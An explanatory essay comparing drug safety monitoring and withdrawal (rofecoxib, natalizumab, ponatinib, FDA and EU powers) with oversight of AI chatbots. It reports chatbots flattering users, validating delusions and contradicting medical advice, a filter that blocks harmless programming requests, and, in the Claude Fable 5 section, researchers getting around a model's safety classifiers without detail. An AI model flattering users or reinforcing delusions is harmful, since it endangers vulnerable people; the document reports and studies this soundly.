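The FDA had the VIGOR results in June 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*. In February 2001 its staff prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular harm. Outside scientists urged the agency to ask for further safety trials, but it did not. In April 2002 the label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes. An analysis published that year found a statistically significant rise in serious events caused by blood clots, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.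 Outsiders could do this analysis because FDA reports included unpublished VIGOR data.

Merck's own publications were less reliable. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes a paper that omitted the deaths of some participants in another Merck trial, Advantage. The paper's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, and had written the first draft.

APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, confirmed that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. The trial was testing whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel, a use for which it had no approval. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had such events. The excess risk appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five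 years after its approval.

| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare stomach and bowel harm | Prevent growths in the bowel |
| Patients | 8,076 | 2,586 |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Events counted | Heart attacks | All events caused by clots |
| Rofecoxib group | 0.5%, or about 20 | 46 |
| Comparison group | 0.1%, or about 4 | 26 |

More than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib by then. The APPROVe trial found about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) applies that rate to all 80 million and estimates a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. This is probably too high, because many people will have taken the drug for far less time than the trial's patients.

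### Comparing groups of patients

In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take a drug and people who don't. They know the size of each group, so they can calculate and compare rates of illness. But doctors choose who gets a drug. A doctor might have preferred rofecoxib to naproxen for frail patients with delicate stomachs, and frail patients may have more heart attacks whichever drug they take. Researchers can adjust for age or smoking, but not for differences that nobody recorded. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* gives the example of hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies suggested that it did not harm the heart, but large randomized trials later found more cardiovascular events among women who took it.

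A nested case-control study needs less data. Researchers start with cohort members who fell ill and compare them with similar members who did not. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used this design to ask how soon British medical records could have revealed the danger of rofecoxib. They found 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and matched them with 10,745 other users by age, sex, medical practice and date. They compared current users, whose last prescription was no more than three months old, with people who had stopped more than six months earlier.

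| | Patients with an event | Matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | 1,350 | 4,025 |
| Past users | 1,533 | 5,532 |

The odds ratio from this table is (1,350/1,533) ÷ (4,025/5,532), or about 1.21. Accounting for the matching and for differences in health lowered the estimate to 1.18, an 18 percent increase in risk (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 29 percent).

An 18 percent increase means 118 events occur where 100 would have occurred without the drug. The drug would have caused 18 of the 118, about 15 percent, and no examination could show which patients those were. If doctors had reported every event in a current user, they would have wrongly blamed the drug in about 85 percent of the reports.

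The other design in the paper, a case-crossover study, compares each patient with the same patient at an earlier time. The team checked whether each patient was taking rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients were taking it in 41.9 percent of the periods just before an event and in 29.1 percent of the earlier ones. The estimated increase in risk was 83 percent. A patient's sex, genes and lifelong habits are the same in every period, so they can't distort the result. But prescribing trends can distort it, because use of a new drug usually grows, making a later period more likely to include a prescription even if the drug is harmless. That may be one reason this estimate is so much higher than the first. A related design, the self-controlled case series, compares how often people fall ill during a risk period, such as the weeks after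 a vaccination, with how often the same people fall ill during the rest of their follow-up.

The case-crossover study would have found a significant increase with two years of data, in mid-2001, and the case-control study with three, in mid-2002. Both dates are well before the withdrawal, but the FDA had the VIGOR results even earlier. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which drug and which harm to examine. An agency running the same test on thousands of drug-harm pairs in 2001 would have had to distinguish rofecoxib from the false alarms. Medical records could have strengthened the case against rofecoxib, but the longest delay came from disagreement about evidence that regulators already had.

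The FDA now has a system for such studies. It launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 and began moving from a pilot to the full system in September 2014, according to *Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science*. Sentinel is a federated network, so insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records. Each partner arranges its data in the same format, with tables for information such as prescriptions, medical visits, deaths and laboratory results, as *Learning to Share Health Care Data* describes. The FDA can send all the partners one program, which they run locally before returning summary results, so the agency can study millions of people without a central file of their medical histories.

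Sentinel has relied mainly on insurance claims, which record filled prescriptions and hospital visits but give little clinical detail. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes plans to link claims to electronic health records. The added detail will help researchers account for differences between patients that they can measure, but patients in Sentinel still don't receive their drugs at random. *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* lists both this lack of randomization and poorly measured patient characteristics as sources of bias.

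A randomized trial removes that bias, but detecting a small increase in risk takes many patients. Suppose 2 percent of untreated patients have a cardiovascular event, about the rate in APPROVe's placebo group, and a drug raises that risk by 18 percent, to 2.36 percent. A trial would need about 26,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The FDA gained the power to order further studies in 2007, too late for rofecoxib. Randomized trials are still slow and expensive, and it is hard to justify assigning people to a drug mainly to learn whether it harms them.

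### Rerunning the model and reading the logs

As with stored medical scans, developers can safely repeat a test on a chatbot if they have kept the version they want to test. Suppose users complain that a chatbot has begun to endorse delusions, and the developer suspects a recent update. Engineers can send the same messages to the old and new versions, many times each because the answers vary. If 5 of 100 replies from the old version endorse the delusion and 30 of 100 from the new one do, the update is responsible, because nothing else changed. They can also turn off one feature at a time, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

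OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company tested the earlier and updated versions of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each of three subjects. Automated graders judged which replies met OpenAI's definition of a good answer. Clinicians separately compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

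| Subject | Earlier GPT-5, acceptable replies | Updated GPT-5, acceptable replies | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The percentages come from deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI wrote the definitions, trained the model with them and ran the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another about a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But both versions were tested on the same conversations, so the comparison is good evidence that the update changed the model's behavior.

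Long conversations are harder to rerun. A user's tenth message responds to the chatbot's ninth reply, so if the new version gives a different ninth reply, the recorded tenth message no longer fits. Researchers can use simulated users instead, though these may not continue the conversation as a real user would. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a test in which simulated users voiced increasingly delusional ideas. Chatbots reinforced the ideas to varying degrees, particularly when the user only hinted at them. *DelusionEval* (2026) is a newer set of tests for delusion-linked behavior.

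Developers can use their logs to learn about real users without staff reading conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The model first labeled each conversation on five broad questions, including whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. A yes led to the related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers kept only the labels and linked them to internal user identifiers, so they could follow a person's use over time.

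A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In the researchers' surveys, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not. The classifiers handled only English and made some mistakes, and the team had checked each against only a small set of examples. They also can't show what happened to a user after the conversation ended.

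Regulators have no comparable access. Under an arrangement like Sentinel's, a regulator could write the classifier, the developer could run it on its own logs, and only the totals would leave the company. Sentinel's partners don't make the drugs they report on, but a developer would be reporting on its own product, so somebody would have to audit the results. Sentinel's records also include diagnoses and deaths, which are missing from chat logs.

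### Delusions and dependence on chatbots

Psychiatrists have begun to study the delusions that some heavy chatbot users develop. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines "AI-associated psychosis" as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. The term is not an established diagnosis. Delusions are far more typical than hallucinations, and the suspected mechanism is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users.

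*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed clinical accounts of psychosis associated with chatbot use. Ms. A, a 26-year-old with no history of psychosis, had missed a lot of sleep when she asked ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. Doctors gave her antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant she took for attention-deficit disorder, and her delusions cleared. She went back to ChatGPT, and three months later the delusions returned.

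Ms. A's case looks like a dechallenge followed by a rechallenge. On the Naranjo scale, it would get 2 points for timing, 1 for improvement and 2 for the return of symptoms, and lose 1 for other possible causes. The total of 4 would make the chatbot a "possible" cause, and one more point for objective evidence would make it a "probable" one. But before the second episode she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling. The scale awards the points for recurrence without separating the chatbot's effect from these other causes.

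Her chat logs record exactly what she was exposed to, which is evidence no drug case has. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form her first delusions. By the second episode, ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot.

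In other cases, timing weakens the claim that a chatbot caused the illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment, so the chatbot may have made his illness harder to treat, but it can't have caused the first symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose manic episode was brought on by drugs. The chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

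Collections of cases show what the reported harms have in common. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from chatbot users and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Two clinicians read each account and agreed on whether delusions were present 71 percent of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. They found signs of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

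Several patterns in the accounts have ordinary explanations. ChatGPT appeared in 68 percent of them, which is about its share of chatbot traffic. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious, but the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said so. Most of the harms began between April and September 2025, which fits OpenAI's April update that made ChatGPT more flattering, but also fits growing use and press coverage. Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection and make no claim about cause or frequency.

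Health records don't depend on people choosing to report a problem. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the notes of a Danish psychiatric service for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, out of nearly 54,000 (PsyPost, *AI and mental health*). That is about 7 in 10,000, but it is a minimum, because the search could only find cases where staff had learned of the chatbot use and written it down. Such entries became more common over time, probably in part because staff grew more aware of the issue, Østergaard told Healthcare in Europe. The search also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patients did worse than similar patients who never used a chatbot.

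The only estimate for users in general comes from OpenAI's logs. The company said in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the same share showed signs of suicidal planning, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people.

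OpenAI warns that rates this low are sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier catches 4 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds 3, and the published rate is 7 in 10,000, or 0.07 percent. If it wrongly flags 0.06 percent, the published rate becomes 0.10 percent, even though the users are the same. The figure also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. To show that the chatbot raised the risk, researchers would need to compare this rate with the rate among similar people who don't use one.

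A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closest to testing cause, though it studied dependence and loneliness, not delusions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

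After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those in the text group. But the voice groups also chatted longer, 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. Time spent was partly a result of the assigned group, so adjusting for it weakens randomization's protection against bias. People who chatted longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for their initial scores. However, the researchers didn't assign chat time, so growing loneliness may have led people to chat more. All participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a smaller study of 89 people who used a chatbot socially every day and 60 who used the internet and AI as they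 normally would.

Comparing the trial with OpenAI's logs shows why random assignment matters. In almost 400,000 logged conversations from late 2024, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. In the trial, text conversations had the most emotional content. One likely reason for the difference is that people who choose to talk to a chatbot differ from those who choose to type. In addition, one analysis counted conversations and the other counted messages, and the trial set the conversation topic for two-thirds of its participants.

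The trial had too few participants, and they used the chatbot too little, for it to reveal psychosis. If none of the 981 participants had developed it, a true rate of about 1 in 330 over the four weeks would still be plausible under the rule of three. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while PsyPost mentions a widely reported case of a man who spent up to 16 hours a day with a chatbot. Researchers couldn't ethically assign anyone to that much use.

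A case-crossover study could examine heavy chatbot use without assigning anyone to it. Researchers would ask people hospitalized with a first psychosis for permission to see their chat logs, then compare their use in the weeks before symptoms began with their use in earlier months. They would have to date the first symptoms carefully. People who are becoming manic often sleep less and talk more, so a surge in chatbot use could be an early sign of the illness rather than a cause.

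## Warnings, restrictions and withdrawal

When a regulator concludes that a drug is harming people, it can warn doctors, limit who takes the drug, or stop its sale. American and European laws specify who may take each step and how a company can contest it. AI developers can also warn users, add safeguards or switch a model off. Governments have begun to order such steps, but the rules are new and incomplete.

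### The steps open to a drug regulator

Label changes are by far the most common step. Fan and colleagues counted 641 safety changes for the 214 orphan drugs they followed. Of these, 453 affected the warnings and precautions, and 48 affected the boxed warning. Over the same period, one company suspended sales of one drug, and none withdrew a drug for safety reasons.

An American company can strengthen a drug's warning on its own initiative, informing the FDA as it does so. Since 2007 the agency has also been able to order a change. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or argue that the label needs no change, and talks can last another 30 days. If the FDA still insists, the company has 15 days to comply and 5 days to appeal within the agency. Before 2007 the FDA had to negotiate changes. Rofecoxib's label gained its heart attack warning almost two years after the agency received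 the trial results.

The FDA can publish a safety communication without the company's consent, often while it is still investigating. Companies also write to doctors directly. In Europe, the company and the agency should agree on the letter's text before it goes out, according to *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014).

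The FDA can restrict a drug's distribution by requiring a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. Some REMS only require the company to send doctors information, while the strictest require doctors, pharmacies and patients to enroll before anyone can receive the drug. The FDA required an early version of the enrollment system when it first approved thalidomide, in 1998, with pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant.

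Most American withdrawals are at least formally voluntary, with the FDA asking and the company agreeing. If the company refuses, the FDA must offer it a hearing before revoking the approval. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena) in October 2020, the hearing took place two years later, and the approval ended in April 2023. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval at once, by declaring an imminent hazard to public health. The company then has a right to a prompt hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug.

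The European Commission grants, suspends and revokes EU-wide medicine approvals on the advice of the European Medicines Agency's scientific committees. A company can ask a committee to re-examine its opinion and can challenge the Commission's decision in court. National agencies decide on the medicines they approved themselves. In an emergency, a country can suspend an EU-approved medicine on its own territory, but it must tell the Commission and the European Medicines Agency by the next working day.

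| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Label change or boxed warning | Company, or FDA by order | Company applies; Commission or national agency decides |
| Safety communication | FDA | European Medicines Agency and national agencies |
| Restricted distribution | FDA, through a REMS | Conditions attached to the approval, which countries put into effect |
| Immediate suspension | Company, or Secretary of Health and Human Services | Commission, or a country on its own territory |
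| Permanent withdrawal | Company, or FDA after offering a hearing | Company, Commission, or national agency for its own approvals |

Because the European system has many decision-makers, doctors in different countries may receive different warnings. Zeitoun and colleagues searched the websites of the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators for letters to doctors and withdrawals concerning 185 medicines that the EU approved between 2001 and 2010. They found 95 letters and withdrawals, but only 20 appeared on all four websites. The French regulator had posted at least one for 50 of the medicines, and the Spanish regulator for 21. When at least two countries announced the same action, a median of 13 days separated the first announcement from the last. Some letters may have reached doctors without appearing online, so the real differences between countries could be smaller.

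### How many drugs leave the market, and when

*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) reports that 22 of the 528 new drugs Health Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 (4.2 percent) had been withdrawn by October 2013. Nineteen were withdrawn for safety reasons, two because they had not shown enough benefit to justify their risks, and one because of concerns about how its clinical trials were conducted. The count includes troglitazone, a diabetes drug that was approved in Canada but never sold there because of a price dispute.

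Four other counts give broadly similar rates. Lexchin cites two, and the others come from Zeitoun and colleagues and from the 2017 study by Downing and colleagues.

| Drugs approved in | Approved | Withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1999 | 548 | 16 | 2.9% |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 22 | 4.2% |
| EU, 1999–2009 | 289 | 16 | 5.5% |
| EU, 2001–2010 | 185 | 5 | 2.7% |
| United States, 2001–2010 | 222 | 3 | 1.4% |

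The studies followed their drugs for different lengths of time and did not all count the same kinds of withdrawal, so the differences between countries mean little.

In Canada, the median time from approval to withdrawal for 22 drugs was 1,271 days, about three and a half years. The schizophrenia drug remoxipride was withdrawn after 231 days, while a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin was on the market for more than 21 years before regulators acted on a cancer risk. Half of the 22 drugs had no serious safety warning before withdrawal. For the other half, the median time from the first serious warning to withdrawal was 329 days. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that destroyed muscle tissue, was withdrawn 23 days after its first serious warning.

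Lexchin compared drugs approved in four successive five-year periods and found that the share withdrawn stayed between 3.9 and 4.4 percent. Over roughly the same years, the number of adverse reaction reports filed annually in Canada rose from 4,663 to 41,923, while prescriptions only doubled. One possible explanation is that monitoring improved while the review before approval became less strict. Lexchin could not test this without Health Canada's internal documents. In its public guidance, the agency said only that decisions on when to act rest on "sound scientific judgement".

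The largest collection of withdrawals, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), covers medicines withdrawn anywhere in the world because of adverse reactions between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason, accounting for 81 of the 462. In 71 percent of cases the evidence consisted mainly of case reports, so regulators and companies have often acted without controlled studies like those that settled the question of rofecoxib. A median of six years passed between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country, and the delay did not consistently shorten over the decades. Only 43 of the products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country.

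### Whether warnings change prescribing

A warning protects patients only if doctors act on it. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, especially in patients who took certain other medicines or had certain illnesses. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning against giving it to such patients, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000) compared prescriptions for three groups of American patients in the years before and after. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26 to 24 percent in the first group, from 30 to 28 percent in the second, and from 60 to 58 percent in the third.

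The company ended ordinary American sales of cisapride in July 2000 and kept a limited program for patients with no good alternative. Canada issued its first serious warning in February 2000, by Lexchin's dates, and the drug left the Canadian market that August, nine years after approval.

Other warnings have had larger effects, some of them unwanted. The FDA warned in 2003 and 2004 that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and adolescents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 percent lower in the second year after the warnings than earlier trends predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22 percent higher. Critics objected that such poisonings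 are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and the researchers found no change in completed suicides. Even so, with such a large fall in prescribing, some of the adolescents who went without treatment probably needed it.

Regulators often strengthen warnings about risks they have already described. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) examined 83 antibody drugs on the American market. The FDA had added 19 specific boxed warnings to these drugs after approval, and 14 of the warnings concerned a risk that the label had already mentioned less prominently, typically several years earlier. Later evidence may have shown that the risk was worse than it first appeared, or doctors may have overlooked the milder warning.

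A doctor who reads a boxed warning usually wants to avoid the harm. So do many people who use AI, and a developer can warn them that a chatbot gives unreliable medical advice. But a public warning that a model can help with attacks advertises it to people who want to break into computer networks, so a developer worried about misuse has to change the model's safeguards or restrict who can use it.

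### Two drugs that returned

In November 2004, the FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) for multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the nervous system. On February 28, 2005, its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that is often fatal. A third case was then found in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Doctors had attributed that patient's death in 2003 to a brain tumor.

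Investigators checked about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no cases beyond the three already known, which put the estimated risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment. Some patients with severe multiple sclerosis told an FDA advisory committee that they would accept the risk. On June 5, 2006, the FDA allowed natalizumab to return with a boxed warning and a restricted program called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to enroll, and doctors had to check patients for signs of infection at fixed intervals.

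Hagan and colleagues list natalizumab among the few antibody drugs that received a boxed warning without a milder warning appearing on the label first. Researchers have since identified factors that raise a patient's risk of PML, including antibodies to the virus that causes it, earlier treatment with drugs that suppress the immune system, and more than two years on natalizumab. Doctors can now use these factors to choose patients, which they could not do when the drug first went on sale.

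Efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, could cause the same infection. European regulators wrote to doctors about the risk, and the drug left the market about three months later, according to Zeitoun and colleagues. A risk of fatal brain infection was much harder to justify for psoriasis, which rarely threatens life and had other treatments.

The FDA approved the leukemia drug ponatinib (Iclusig) in December 2012. As patients stayed on it longer, more of them developed dangerous clots and narrowed blood vessels. By October 2013, about 24 percent of patients in one trial had suffered a serious event of this kind after a median of 1.3 years of treatment, as had about 48 percent in an earlier trial after a median of 2.7 years. On October 31, the FDA published these figures and announced that the manufacturer, Ariad, had agreed to its request to suspend sales. Patients who were already benefiting from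 the drug could apply to keep taking it.

The FDA allowed ponatinib back on the market on December 20. It limited the approved use to patients with a particular mutation and those for whom no similar drug was suitable, and required stronger warnings and a program to inform prescribers. Fan and colleagues report that the drug returned after two months because its benefits outweighed its risks in this narrower group. The European Medicines Agency had the same evidence and kept ponatinib on sale with new precautions.

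### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a general-purpose AI model off the market for the first time. The American company Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. On the same day it gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. To make Fable 5 safe for general use, the company added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look dangerous.

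Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of these safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the government on June 11, according to a Politico report summarized in the Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Senior officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company, but a person familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that it had suddenly received a 90-minute deadline, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

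At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

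The government's reasons reached the public mostly through the press. Reporters who saw copies of Lutnick's letter described it differently. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries obtaining the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology that could serve such users (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Anthropic disputed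 this and said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. No tester had found a universal one, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, other companies would have to stop releasing models. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

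The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk of diversion. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

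Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

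The new filter's safety benefit depends on whether weaker models could produce the same results as those in Amazon's report, which is disputed. Anthropic says that several could. If so, the filter mainly inconveniences honest programmers, and the bypass did not justify shutting the model down. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a technical assessment that would let outsiders compare its case with Anthropic's.

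### Speed, reasons and appeal

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew, without government involvement, an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but that it released the update because test scores and trial users' reactions were good. The release was complete on April 25. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

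| | Natalizumab | Ponatinib | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the market | 3 months | 10 months | 3 days | 3 days |
| Who stopped it | Its makers, after talks with the FDA | Its maker, at the FDA's request | OpenAI | Anthropic, after a government order |
| Time away | 15 months | 7 weeks | Did not return | 19 days |
| Terms of return | Enrollment and regular checks | Narrower use, stronger warnings | None | New filter, commitments to the government |
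| Evidence made public | Cases and estimated risk | Rates of harm in trials | Users' conversations, OpenAI's account | Anthropic's account, press reports |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can remove it everywhere in an evening, while a drug company has to reach pharmacies, hospitals and patients who have the drug at home. Restoring a hosted model is just as easy, so a mistaken suspension does less lasting damage than a mistaken drug withdrawal, which may leave patients without treatment for months. Still, some businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost service even though none of their staff were foreign, as Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

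The order also lacked some features that make a drug suspension tolerable. Leukemia patients could apply to stay on ponatinib, but Fable 5's users had no such exception. Any doctor who meets TOUCH's conditions can enroll, whereas Mythos 5 went first to institutions on a government list. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had itself limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

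The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the suspension for lacking a public standard. In its view, nobody outside the government knows what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe enough to return. The government also did not publish its reasoning or provide a way to contest it. Cato opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the FDA at least works under a law that requires technical grounds, allows appeals and gives Congress oversight. Cato also fears that officials could use such loose powers to punish companies they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

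Drug regulators don't have a precise public threshold either. Lexchin found Health Canada's criteria vague, and the FDA's decision on natalizumab came down to whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable for people with that disease. But the FDA discussed the question with outside experts in public and had an estimate of the risk. In the Fable 5 case, no agreed measure existed. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a bypass on four points:

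- how much ability it gives someone beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

A bypass would score low on the first criterion if it unlocked only what weaker models can already do. Drug regulators similarly consider whether patients have other treatments. Anthropic would use the scores to decide how quickly to respond, and governments could use them to decide when to step in. The proposal sets no score at which a model should be withdrawn, and the companies drafting it would be subject to the result.

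The legal basis of the order was also uncertain. Lutnick used a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. Other experts doubted that it covers a model that foreigners use while it stays on American servers. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the order raised important questions for American AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Export rules let a company ask the department to reconsider a decision, but the 2018 law exempts such decisions from the usual court review, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

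### Powers of the European Commission

The EU has a written procedure that the United States lacks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, including by testing it through the developer's servers. It can then ask the developer to comply with the rules or to reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

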